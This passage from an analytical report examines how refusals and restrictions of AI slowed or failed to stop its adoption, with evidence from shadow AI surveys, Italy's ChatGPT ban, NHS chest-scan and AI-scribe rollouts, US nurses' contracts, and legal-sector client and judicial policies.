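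The estimate for US doctors is cruder. If 72% would use AI with their employer's approval, as the AMA survey might suggest, and 15% admit to using unauthorised tools, as in the Wolters Kluwer survey, the leak rate is about a fifth. This is probably too low for hospitals that refuse AI, because the 15% includes doctors whose hospitals already supply approved tools and who have less reason to look elsewhere. Doctors may also underreport their use. But the 15% may use these tools only occasionally, which would make the true rate lower. Both a fifth and a half are plausible.

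### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban in a single country should give clearer evidence than differences between employers. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban later that month after its developer, OpenAI, responded. The ban was a regulator's order rather than a refusal or an informal brake, but it is a rare chance to see what people do when they lose a chatbot they already use.

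Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, report a very different result from their study's first version, which came out within weeks of the ban. The first version tracked the hourly output of over 8,000 professional software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that the use of tools for evading blocks rose.

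For the later version, Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with its mistakes or distracting them.

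The halving of output comes from a version that its authors have replaced, so it shouldn't be used as evidence that bans are costly. But evasion rose in both versions.

It is unclear how much of the developers' ChatGPT use continued during the ban. The evasion data cover Italian internet users in general, so they can't show what share of the developers, or of their ChatGPT sessions, got round the block. The developers' output could have stayed steady because they evaded the ban, because they switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available, or because the ChatGPT of early 2023 wasn't helping them much. The ban also lasted only a few weeks, and the study covers the first of them.

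An employer's ban is easier to get round than Italy's, because the chatbot still works on phones the employer doesn't control. But an employer can discipline people who ignore its ban, whereas the Italian authority's dispute was with OpenAI, not with users.

### Why staff turn to unapproved tools

Surveys and bans show that some people keep using AI without approval, but reveal little about why. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between December 2025 and April 2026, with 32 senior people at 27 Australian organisations that run energy, water and communications services. None of these is a hospital, law firm or airline, but regulators similarly expect them to keep records and show that their systems are under control.

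Leaders at 26 of the 27 organisations said staff were using unapproved AI, and one estimated the share at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Staff mostly used it to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and write code. Leaders saw no sign of staff secretly running AI agents that act on their own, and several said their most sensitive systems were locked down. This fits the earlier distinction between tools that someone must install and tools that anyone can open.

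The most common reason for using unapproved AI was to save time. The tools were also free or cheap and already on people's phones, and staff took some executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to use it. At one organisation, some internal databases dated from the 1980s, so an outside chatbot could seem far more capable than anything the employer offered.

Many of the reasons involved delay rather than refusal, which this report calls friction. One leader said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles can't adopt new technology quickly, and another said that approved tools cost money. Staff waiting on a budget cycle behave much like staff facing a ban, so a hospital that plans to approve an AI scribe next year may have as much unapproved use in the meantime as one that has rejected it. Some managers openly accepted this. One said, "We'll probably block it after we've given them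 a corporate-sanctioned version."

Other unapproved use began when software suppliers switched on AI features in products that the organisation had already approved, and staff tried them before anyone had assessed the risk. Blocking every public chatbot would not prevent this, and neither the employer nor its staff would necessarily think of it as shadow AI.

Leaders' accounts are an imperfect guide to what staff do, because leaders know only what their monitoring software detects and what people tell them, and both may miss use on personal devices. That matters most for the one organisation that reported no unapproved use, which credited its early and comprehensive blocking of AI tools. The ban may have worked, but leaders elsewhere warned that blocking moves use to personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all", so leaders cannot tell whether staff are obeying a ban or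 evading it on their phones.

The timing of the early ban is one reason to think it may really have worked. The organisation blocked the tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, before staff had built their work around them. At another organisation, the rules came after people were already using ChatGPT, and "the inertia of that has continued". If habits matter this much, refusing a tool before staff have tried it should lead to less unapproved use than withdrawing it later. Few employers in medicine or law could still refuse chatbots that early, though they could do so with a newer kind of tool.

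In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, a 2025 interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some participants worked for companies that restricted generative AI. One wondered whether to use it "behind the scenes" and keep the job, or to go without and be slower than colleagues. Three used it on their personal laptops but not on company devices. Obeying a ban is a greater disadvantage for someone who relies on AI to keep pace with sighted colleagues than for most people. Another participant, to whom other employees sometimes reported, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to go on doing so as long as the work was good. Employees probably often break a rule that supervisors choose not to enforce, but a survey of company policies would still record it as a ban.

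The Australian leaders reported harm, though none of it was catastrophic. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and in one case code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. One organisation's monitoring raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several leaders still described the incidents as minor. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that this reassures people too much, because each harmless breach makes the next one seem normal and nobody revisits the rules until something serious happens. They also point out that if an unrecorded chatbot helped to write a document, the organisation may be unable to show a regulator how staff produced it.

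### Whether an approved tool replaces the private ones

If staff use their own AI tools only because their employer offers none, they should stop once it provides some. Many of the Australian organisations were relying on this, usually by buying Microsoft Copilot. "If you don't give them the tools, they'll find a way," one leader said, and another expected a common tool to reduce shadow AI. Leaders thought approved tools reduced the risk, but said staff also kept using public ones, particularly when the approved version lacked something they wanted.

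The UK figures suggest the same. The Nuffield Trust found that 13% of GPs used only practice-provided tools and 4% used both kinds, so nearly a quarter of the GPs who used a practice tool also used one of their own. Among the other GPs, only 13% used one they had found themselves. GPs who like AI are more likely to use whatever is available, from any source, so the difference doesn't show that giving a GP an approved tool leads them to seek out others. It does show that the keenest users, who probably account for much of the use, don't limit themselves to what the practice has approved.

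Unapproved use is harder to identify in Denmark, because even the customised chatbots that employers provided were most often versions of ChatGPT. A worker who reports using ChatGPT every week may be using the company's secure version, a personal account, or both.

Unapproved use that continues after an employer approves a tool raises the break-even leak rate, as in the earlier example where a tenth of use remained unapproved. Suppose that a quarter of the staff who have an approved tool also use a private one, and that they do half their AI work on it. About an eighth of all use would then be unapproved even with open adoption. If unapproved use is still assumed to do three times as much harm as approved use, the break-even rate would be about 42%. That is close to the 44% from the Danish comparison of people who had ever used a chatbot and well above the 25% for daily users, but far below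 the 72% and 90% from comparing employers who did nothing with those who only bought a chatbot.

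## Hospitals: chest-scan AI, AI note-taking and nurses' contracts

Within medicine, refusal should delay hospital tools the most, because staff can't install most of them for themselves. To show that refusal caused a delay, researchers need a planned start date, an actual one, and an account of what happened in between. They have all three for an NHS programme that introduced AI into chest diagnosis.

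### The chest-scan programme

In mid-2023 NHS England announced £21 million for AI to detect lung cancer and other conditions on chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to regional imaging networks, which help hospitals share diagnostic services, and covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts (the NHS organisations that run general hospitals). *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks as they bought and installed the software, drawing on interviews with 51 people, observation of 57 meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents.

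NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools that December. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely did so much later.

| | Contract signed | In clinical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| Network 1 | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Network 2 | September 2024 | January 2025 |
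| Network 3 | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |

The contracts were four to ten months late. The plan allowed about a month between signing and first use, but these networks needed two to nine months. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives April 2024 as the date the first trusts in the programme went live, while the earlier paper gives May. Tools were live in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, so about a third of the trusts had still not started 18 months after the planned date.

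Most of the recorded causes of delay were practical problems. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some panel members struggled with the volume of technical documents. Every network then had queries from losing companies disputing the results, and some companies alleged bias or mounted legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their members. Some chose one trust to sign and had the others agree to adopt its contract, while elsewhere each trust signed its own, and this added several weeks.

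Installation was slow for similar reasons. Trusts store and report scans on different systems, so engineers often had to repeat the connection work at each trust. One network used the programme to move its trusts to a common image archive, which delayed the AI but could make later tools easier to add. Many trusts couldn't or wouldn't process safety and data forms that differed from their own, and some approval committees met infrequently. Clinicians fitted this work around patient care, partly during a busy winter. Interviewees said a dedicated project manager made an important difference, but not every trust had one.

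Doubts about AI itself played a smaller part. Some senior clinicians worried that the software would make decisions without them, and asked who would be accountable if it missed a condition. Others feared for their jobs. The training didn't address these concerns, which probably made staff harder to engage, but Ramsay and colleagues describe no trust that refused the software because of them.

Refusal would have been hard to detect in this study, though. Networks applied for the money, so a trust that did not want AI would probably never have entered the programme. It's unclear how many of the other 58 acute trusts were unwilling, and how many were unsuccessful or not ready. Most of the interviewees were also people running the project, and Ramsay and colleagues accept that the study may have missed staff with less positive views.

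Patients can't have contributed much to the delay, because few would have known about the software. Two of the ten networks had no plans to tell patients about it, another would tell only those who asked, and only one was considering telling patients directly.

Some of the delay did improve safety, though nobody intended it as a refusal. Several trusts ran the software in "shadow mode", in which it processed scans without affecting care. At one site, a hazard assessment identified a risk that untrained staff might see the AI's results, because the hospital controlled access to its imaging system by group. The site introduced a formal training log, but recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department. Evans and colleagues argue that some friction in NHS buying is necessary, because it gives experts from different fields time to pool what they know.

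Central funding and an existing purchasing framework helped stroke software reach every stroke centre in England, but the chest programme fell behind schedule despite having both.

### One product in five hospitals

A smaller study, *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025), shows more precisely what takes time. Five hospitals in England and Wales tried to introduce the same software, which looks for spinal fractures on CT scans taken for other reasons. Each hospital first had to approve how the software would handle patient data, and its engineers then had to connect it to the imaging system.

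| Hospital | Months from agreement to data approval | Months from approval to first scan | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | |
| E | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Hospitals B and E approved the data handling in about half the time the others took, but they analysed their first scans only one to three months before the others. They lost most of the time they had saved to a longer wait for installation. Vijjhalwar and colleagues attribute the installation delays to coordination with outside suppliers, the availability of NHS IT staff and differences in local capability.

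A union or ethics committee at hospital B could therefore have objected for six months while the IT work was stalled, without changing the date of the first scan.

The amount of paperwork doesn't explain the differences either. Hospital B asked for the most forms but approved fastest, while hospital A asked for the fewest and was among the slowest. Staffing was a more likely cause, since each hospital had a single contact for data approval, often with no cover for holidays or sickness.

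Hospital D came closest to a refusal. Its data-governance team spent 12 months corresponding about where clinical care ended and research began. After the hospital's head of research helped to settle that, the team raised questions about indemnity and procurement that no other hospital had raised, and was unsure when the IT work could happen. The hospital and the project then agreed that the hospital should withdraw. Nobody in this account opposed using AI to find fractures, and the hospital's lead clinician was the only one of the five with experience of introducing AI. But the withdrawal left patients in the same position as a vote against AI would have.

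Vijjhalwar and colleagues, two of whom work for the software's manufacturer, reconstructed the dates afterwards from emails, forms and meeting records. A research grant paid for the lead clinicians' time, so a hospital without one might take longer.

### What the chest-scan delay cost

How much refusal harms patients depends on how much the software would have helped them. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, tested one of its main uses, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports the results for 93,326 X-rays and the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

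With prioritisation, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Referral rates, time to treatment and cancer stage were also similar. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said the bottleneck was "everything that happens next", such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot.

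The trial covers only part of what the chest programme does. Ramsay and colleagues list the functions that ten of the networks chose for their tools, and most chose several.

| Use of the AI | Networks out of 10 | Did LungIMPACT test it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putting urgent scans first | 8 | Yes, for X-rays and lung cancer |
| Pointing out signs of lung cancer | 9 | No |
| Pointing out other problems, such as a collapsed lung | 6 | No |
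| Spotting misplaced feeding or breathing tubes | 5 | No |
| Finding fractures in patients with cancer | 3 | No |

A trust that wanted the software only to reorder X-rays for suspected cancer probably harmed its cancer patients very little by starting a year late. But it went without faster reporting for that year, which could matter more for patients with a collapsed lung or a misplaced tube, for whom 13 hours is a long time. One network also used AI on CT scans, which the trial didn't test.

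The largest uncertainty is about using AI as a second reader, which radiologists consult after making their own assessment. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the AI had flagged the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist's report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had thought the X-ray abnormal. If radiologists had seen the AI's result and acted on it, some of the 53 would probably have been diagnosed sooner. However, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, or about 28,000, which is more than 500 disagreements for each of these cancers. Checking them all would add a lot of work for radiologists, whose workload the software was supposed to reduce.

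So the delay to the chest programme probably did little harm in one of its main uses and an unknown amount in the others. During the delay, networks shared documents and lessons with each other to get the software working, rather than to study it deliberately.

### AI scribes and the June 2025 order

Doctors could use AI scribes without waiting for a hospital to install them, and many did so before the NHS had any system for checking them. NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025, and NHS England and the government both promoted them as a way to cut paperwork. According to Tech Monitor, the guidance cited trials in which scribes had shortened consultations, and it also set requirements for data security and clinical safety. NHS England thought at the time that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation was probably a medical device.

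On 9 June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS organisations that products that didn't meet NHS England's standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. NHS bodies were ordered to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to a news report excerpted in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). Trusts, practices or individual clinicians would be liable if they carried on.

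Surrey and Sussex LMCs, local committees that represent GPs, summarised the terms for their members. Any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status, the UK's lowest risk class for medical devices. Each practice also needed a data-protection assessment and a safety case, with a trained clinical safety officer overseeing the work. The committees thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint an officer, and noted that many regional NHS boards couldn't yet help consistently.

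David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, responded that NHS England should check the products itself. The BMA also advised GPs to pause using AI scribes unless they had carried out the data-protection and safety checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech*.

It's not obvious whether this was a refusal or the enforcement of a law. NHS England runs the health service, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Some of NHS England's demands, such as the data-protection assessment, rested on existing legal duties. But the MHRA later decided that many scribes that summarise are not medical devices. With hindsight, NHS England's demand for Class I status went further than the law required, so that part of the order was an informal brake on adoption.

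### Whether the order slowed scribes

Digital Health writes that regulatory uncertainty held back the adoption of scribes, which is plausible. Nobody seems to have counted how many practices stopped using a scribe in June 2025, how many switched and how many carried on. The order came after the tools had spread, when habits make a ban hardest to enforce. The Nuffield Trust's survey that year found many GPs using AI tools they had obtained themselves.

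Anyone who tried to comply with the order would have found few products that met it. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a search of the UK market in the first half of November 2025, five months after the order, that found 118 AI scribes on offer. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's public register. Most products carried some statement about data protection, but supporting evidence was rare. The search covered what companies said publicly, so it may have missed a few compliant products, and it couldn't measure which products doctors were using.

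NHS England (2025) had already invited suppliers that October to apply for a national registry, provided they held Class I status and had a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital tools. The registry opened with 19 suppliers in January 2026, seven months after the order.

A practice that obeyed the order and waited for the list therefore went without a scribe for at least seven months. Digital Health describes a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. Appointments with a scribe were 8.2% shorter, which is about 50 seconds of a ten-minute appointment, and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. NHS England sponsored the study and it tested a single product, so other scribes may save less time, but practices that complied probably did miss some of these benefits.

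The registry met only part of the BMA's request. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their applications are complete. Pulse asked NHS England whether practices could buy only from the list, and was told that the final decision lay with local NHS organisations (*GPs urged to use NHSE-listed AI transcription tools in patient consultations*). Practices could still be liable for errors. The previous year, a conference of local GP leaders had called for state-backed indemnity for claims arising from AI failures.

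Purchasing did increase. HTN (2026) reported that hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire awarded Accurx, one of the listed suppliers, a £1.9 million contract for scribes after comparing five bids. New data protection guidance followed in the spring. Its main message, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), is that clinicians don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in that patient's care but must be open about it. By 8 October 2026, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers.

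### What the regulator decided

The MHRA published its own guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, a scribe's legal status depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in instructions, labels and advertising, not on whether it uses generative AI. Five of the guidance's nine example products are not medical devices, including scribes that transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter, or suggest billing and diagnostic codes from terms used in the conversation, provided that a clinician reviews the result. The other four are devices, including one that suggests diagnoses as optional "insights" and one that orders tests without a clinician's approval.

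Marketing can determine whether a scribe counts as a medical device. In one of these pairs, both scribes summarise a conversation, but only one is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A company can avoid device rules for a plain summariser by making no medical claims about it, but a disclaimer doesn't help if the company makes such claims elsewhere.

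NHS England changed its own rules on the same day. The terms of the 2025 order and the present position compare as follows.

| | June 2025 | Since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scribe that only summarises | At least a Class I device | Not a device if it has no medical purpose |
| Scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatment | Device | Device |
| Local safety case and data-protection assessment | Required | Required |
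| National list of suppliers | None | 30 self-certified suppliers |
| Liability for errors | Mostly local | Mostly local |

The device-status requirement, which most products had failed to meet, is looser than in 2025. The NHS gave up less than it might seem, because manufacturers of Class I devices don't need certification by an outside body. The practical loss comes after the sale, because makers of plain summarisers are now exempt from medical device makers' legal duty to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

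Other requirements have become more detailed. In its revised guidance, NHS England tells organisations to audit the accuracy of notes, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, check that a product works for patients with different accents, and watch for patients who avoid care because they object to being recorded. Pilots can last no longer than four months, and suppliers must still comply during them. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England also asks hospital boards to secure contracts that let them audit a supplier and respond when the underlying AI model changes.

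The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the change. It argues that a scribe that decides what belongs in a summary is making judgements that can influence treatment, and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. It also warns that under-regulation now could lead to "a much larger correction further down the line", which is close to Collingridge's concern about acting too late. The college still wants scribes adopted rapidly and connected to patient records. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that clinicians haven't been trained to judge how accurate the products are. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, welcomed the clarity.

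The law firm Mills & Reeve sees less of a shift. Its *AVT* (2026) describes the MHRA's guidance as a clarification of how the agency already applied the rules. The firm could be right about the regulator and the college right about the NHS, because NHS England had asked for more.

The order on AI scribes was followed by published standards that buyers can check products against, but it's much less clear that the order led to them. NHS England had issued its first guidance before the order and was already developing a national plan when it sent the letter. The standards also arrived after scribes were in wide use, so doctors and patients had no protected period in which to learn how scribes fail. The order's clearest effect may have been on suppliers, who had to gather evidence of compliance to get on the list.

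England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened the most direct study of harm on 6 August 2026. It is investigating whether AI scribes in hospitals have contributed to patient harm and who is accountable for their safety. It expects to report in the summer of 2027, according to Mills & Reeve. Meanwhile, NHS England is setting up national support to help trusts adopt scribes, starting with outpatient clinics.

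### Nurses' contracts in the United States

US nurses' unions have more formal power over AI than British GPs because they can strike over a contract. On 12 January 2026, nurses went on strike at three New York hospital systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts in mid-February, and that those at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a tentative deal later that month. All the contracts include safeguards on AI, according to AJMC (2026).

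Similar clauses then spread to other hospitals. Nurses in Kingston, New York, won AI safeguards in the spring, according to WKIP's *Kingston Nurses Approve Three-Year Contract With Raises, Safety Steps* (2026). The New York State Nurses Association, the union in all these disputes, announced another agreement in August at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist. On 26 October nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified the contract with the AI protections that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette covered.

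The public descriptions of these clauses are short. The most specific is NYSNA's summary of the Brooklyn agreement, which lists "provisions to protect RN [registered nurse] clinical judgement". Such a clause would presumably let a nurse override an algorithm's recommendation without punishment. That would change how staff use a tool, but not whether or when the hospital buys it. The same summary describes stronger enforcement of staffing levels, including new language that stops the hospital from delaying grievances by rejecting arbitrators.

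Staffing and pay mattered more than AI in these negotiations. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reported that staffing was a major issue in Pittsburgh and that the nurses had voted overwhelmingly to authorise a strike. When a union settles on a whole package, outsiders can't tell what it gave up for the AI clause or whether the hospital resisted it. A hospital might readily accept an AI clause that didn't block any of its plans.

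Nobody seems to have published a case in which one of these clauses made a hospital delay or withdraw an AI tool. The contracts are recent, and a hospital that dropped a plan after the union objected would have no reason to announce it. In the one test reported so far, Montefiore moved to cut 12 nursing posts as part of an AI restructuring in July 2026, about five months after its nurses ratified their contract, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026). The outlet is hostile to the union's leadership and called the contract's protections meaningless, so its account needs confirmation from other sources. If it's accurate, the clause didn't prevent the hospital from proposing the cuts.

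The Kaiser Permanente agreement shouldn't count as an obstacle to AI adoption, because it gives the unions no veto and aims to speed up the use of AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the agreement as a landmark.

The staggered dates of these contracts do offer a way to measure the clauses' effect. NewYork-Presbyterian's main hospitals settled about six months before Brooklyn Methodist, which belongs to the same system. If the clauses slow adoption, Brooklyn Methodist should have adopted AI tools for nurses faster than the main hospitals during those months. But a single owner may introduce software everywhere at once, or hold it back everywhere while one hospital is still bargaining, which would weaken the comparison.

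### Guidance from the hospitals' accreditor

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry-backed group, published national guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers governance, patient privacy and disclosure, data security, quality monitoring after a tool is in use, confidential reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training.

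The guidance came while US doctors were already taking up AI. The share using it roughly doubled between 2023 and early 2026, according to the AMA's surveys. The guidance also came before the New York strikes, so the strikes can't have prompted it, though the nurses' unions had been raising concerns about AI for some time.

Hospitals can ignore the guidance, so it isn't yet an enforced safety standard. The Joint Commission could enforce it by adding the guidance's points to the inspections that hospitals already have to pass. A union could enforce it at a single hospital by getting those points into its next contract. A nurse who found that nobody was monitoring a tool could then file a grievance.

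## Law: client contracts, court orders and bar guidance

Refusal should slow the adoption of AI less in law than in hospitals, because a lawyer can do much of the work with a chatbot in a browser. Clients, judges, bar associations and law firms have tried to restrict its use anyway. Clients are in the strongest position, because they can write conditions into the contract and hire another firm if theirs won't accept them.

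### Terms that clients set

Large companies often send their law firms *outside counsel guidelines*, which add to the engagement letter (the contract between client and firm). Law360, a legal news service, says they usually cover fees, expenses, budgets, staffing and conflicts of interest. Some now cover AI too. They can require the firm to ask before using AI on the company's matters, forbid it to put the company's documents into certain tools, or ban AI entirely.

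A model policy from the Illinois ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, requires checks before anyone uses an approved AI tool for a client. The lawyer responsible for the matter must look for restrictions in the client's agreement, data protection rules, and limits that the client's own contracts pass down to its suppliers. If the client sells to California's state government, for example, the state's purchasing rules on generative AI may also bind its law firm. Clients can also file an opt-out. A client's refusal therefore keeps approved AI out of that client's matters but leaves the firm free to use it for other clients.

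Some contracts still restrict AI for reasons that no longer apply. Sneider (2026), in *AI and Your Existing Contracts*, quotes the US law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which in a November 2025 analysis called contractual limits on data use the biggest challenge for companies adopting AI in 2026. Many of the clauses date from 2023 and 2024, when "firms did not have access to enterprise AI models" and worried that AI companies would train their models on client data. The major vendors now say they don't train on business customers' data, but a clause that forbids any AI processing still applies. A single company may have "hundreds or even thousands" of contracts to check.

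Debevoise was writing about companies' contracts in general, not outside counsel guidelines, but a law firm with several hundred clients has much the same problem. Sneider, a consultant who advises companies on such reviews, says that for each contract a company can renegotiate the terms, keep that client's data out of AI tools, or accept the risk of a breach and record why. Keeping the data out slows adoption, while accepting the risk lets the use continue in possible breach of the contract.

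A lawyer can quickly draft a contract clause banning AI, but removing it takes the agreement of both sides. Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that people can easily reverse therefore applies to refusing a technology as well as to adopting one. An expiry date, say after 18 months, would have solved most of this problem by forcing both sides to look at the newer tools.

Other guidelines don't mention AI. According to the trade publication Conventus Law, most guidelines in force predate firms' use of AI and often don't address which tools a firm can use or who reviews the output. This is compatible with Debevoise's account, because some contracts can be too strict while others don't mention AI, but nobody seems to have published a count of either kind.

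Clients also have trouble checking that a firm follows their rules on AI. Intapp, which sells compliance software to law firms, argues that clients' guidelines ask for proof of how a firm used AI on a particular matter, and that a general AI policy doesn't supply it. The company has an interest in persuading firms of this, but the distinction is sound, because a policy records only what a firm intends. Checking gets harder when the firm passes document review to an outside vendor with its own AI tools, a risk that Bloomberg Government's *The AI Black Box in Legal Subcontracting* (2025) describes.

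### What clients know and what they want

The best figures on clients come from a 2025 survey of 657 in-house legal staff in 30 countries by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for company lawyers, and Everlaw, which sells AI software for litigation. According to Everlaw's *Generative AI’s Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*, 59% didn't know whether their law firms used generative AI on their matters, and another 37% thought at least some did. Although they buy legal services professionally, these staff were more likely to say they didn't know than the patients Pew surveyed.

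The survey also found that 80% of respondents neither encouraged nor required their firms to use AI, about 20% encouraged or required it, and only 1% prohibited it. This shows that outright bans were rare in 2025, but not how common other restrictions were, because the question offered no answer between "we do not encourage or require it" and "we prohibit it". A company that lets its firms use AI only with written permission, and never on its confidential documents, would probably have chosen the first answer and been counted in the 80%.

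Company bans on AI probably became rarer between 2024 and 2025, but Everlaw's headline figures make the change look much larger than it was. Everlaw reports that companies were rapidly lifting bans, because the share of US respondents citing one fell from 29% to 9%. Only people who neither used nor planned to use generative AI answered that question, and by 2025 they were 2% of the US sample. All the 2025 percentages for the question are multiples of one eleventh (9%, 27%, 36%, 45% and so on), which suggests that about 11 people answered and only one of them cited a ban. As a share of all US respondents, those citing a ban fell from about 3% to about 0.2%.

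Clients' own use of generative AI for legal work rose from 23% to 52% of US respondents in the same period. Most respondents who encouraged their law firms to use it did so informally, and only 22% of them did so through their outside counsel guidelines. Companies with revenue of $10 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to encourage AI as those below $1 billion (28% against 15%), and 39% of the large companies that encouraged it did so in their guidelines. Some companies therefore now use outside counsel guidelines, which carried bans in 2023, to encourage AI.

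Money is the main reason. In the survey, 61% said they were likely to push for changes in how law firms deliver and price their work, but 59% had seen no savings from their firms' use of AI. Of those without savings, 58% blamed firms for not adjusting their prices. Among US respondents, 64% expected AI to reduce their reliance on outside providers for routine work. Hirschman would call this exit, and it hurts firms that are slow to use AI or pass on the savings, rather than firms that use it. However, the survey is more than a year old, and Everlaw gains if law firms believe their clients want AI.

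*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more individual clients are consulting AI for legal guidance before they hire a lawyer. In the Everlaw survey, in-house lawyers' most common concern, at 70%, was that people who aren't lawyers would rely on generative AI for legal guidance.

### AI in judges' own chambers

Judges can refuse to use AI in their own work and can try to restrict its use by the lawyers who appear before them. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) studied judges' own use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025, they emailed a five-minute survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the main US federal courts, and received 112 responses.

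More than 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. For their clerks and other staff, 20.4% formally prohibited AI and 17.6% discouraged it, while another third permitted or encouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. The 38% who prohibited or discouraged staff use were not necessarily the same judges as the 38% who had never used any of the listed tools at work.

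Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of nine percentage points either way, which would put the true share of judges who restrict AI in chambers between about 29% and 47%. That margin covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that the judges who ignored the survey resemble those who answered. With a response rate of 22%, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If none of the judges who didn't answer this question restricted AI, the true figure for the sample would be 8%, and if all of them did, it would be 87%. Neither extreme is believable. But if the judges who didn't answer were only half as likely to restrict AI as those who answered, the figure would be about 23%, below the bottom of that 29% to 47% range.

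The low response rate might also have distorted the results by skewing the mix of judges. Bankruptcy judges replied more often than any other group, and only 6.7% of them formally prohibited AI, compared with about 26% of district judges and magistrate judges. Weighting the answers by the actual number of judges of each kind raises the overall share with a formal prohibition only slightly, from 20% to about 22%. Weighting cannot correct for judges who did not reply because they dislike AI, or because they use it and would rather not say so.

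Judges' comments suggest that "prohibited" often means less than a full ban. One judge who chose that answer lets clerks use AI only in Westlaw, a legal research service. Another allows AI for general information. Jaitley and colleagues concede that "discouraged" was ambiguous, because some judges who picked it described uses they allowed. Several other judges blamed a lack of approved tools, which is a practical obstacle rather than a refusal. One wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools "are basically nil".

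The best uses of delay in the legal evidence come from two of the judges with a formal ban, who are holding off while someone finds out how AI tools fail. One let clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal work, and banned AI for case research and decisions after the team agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits. The other is keeping generative AI out of chambers until colleagues in other courts finish testing it and the courts' administrative office gives clear directions. Two comments are too few to show how common this is.

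These figures don't measure how much AI use continues where judges have refused it. Judges answered on behalf of their staff and may not know whether a clerk uses AI on a phone. One respondent called AI use grounds for dismissal, which would give a clerk in those chambers a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

### Orders about court filings

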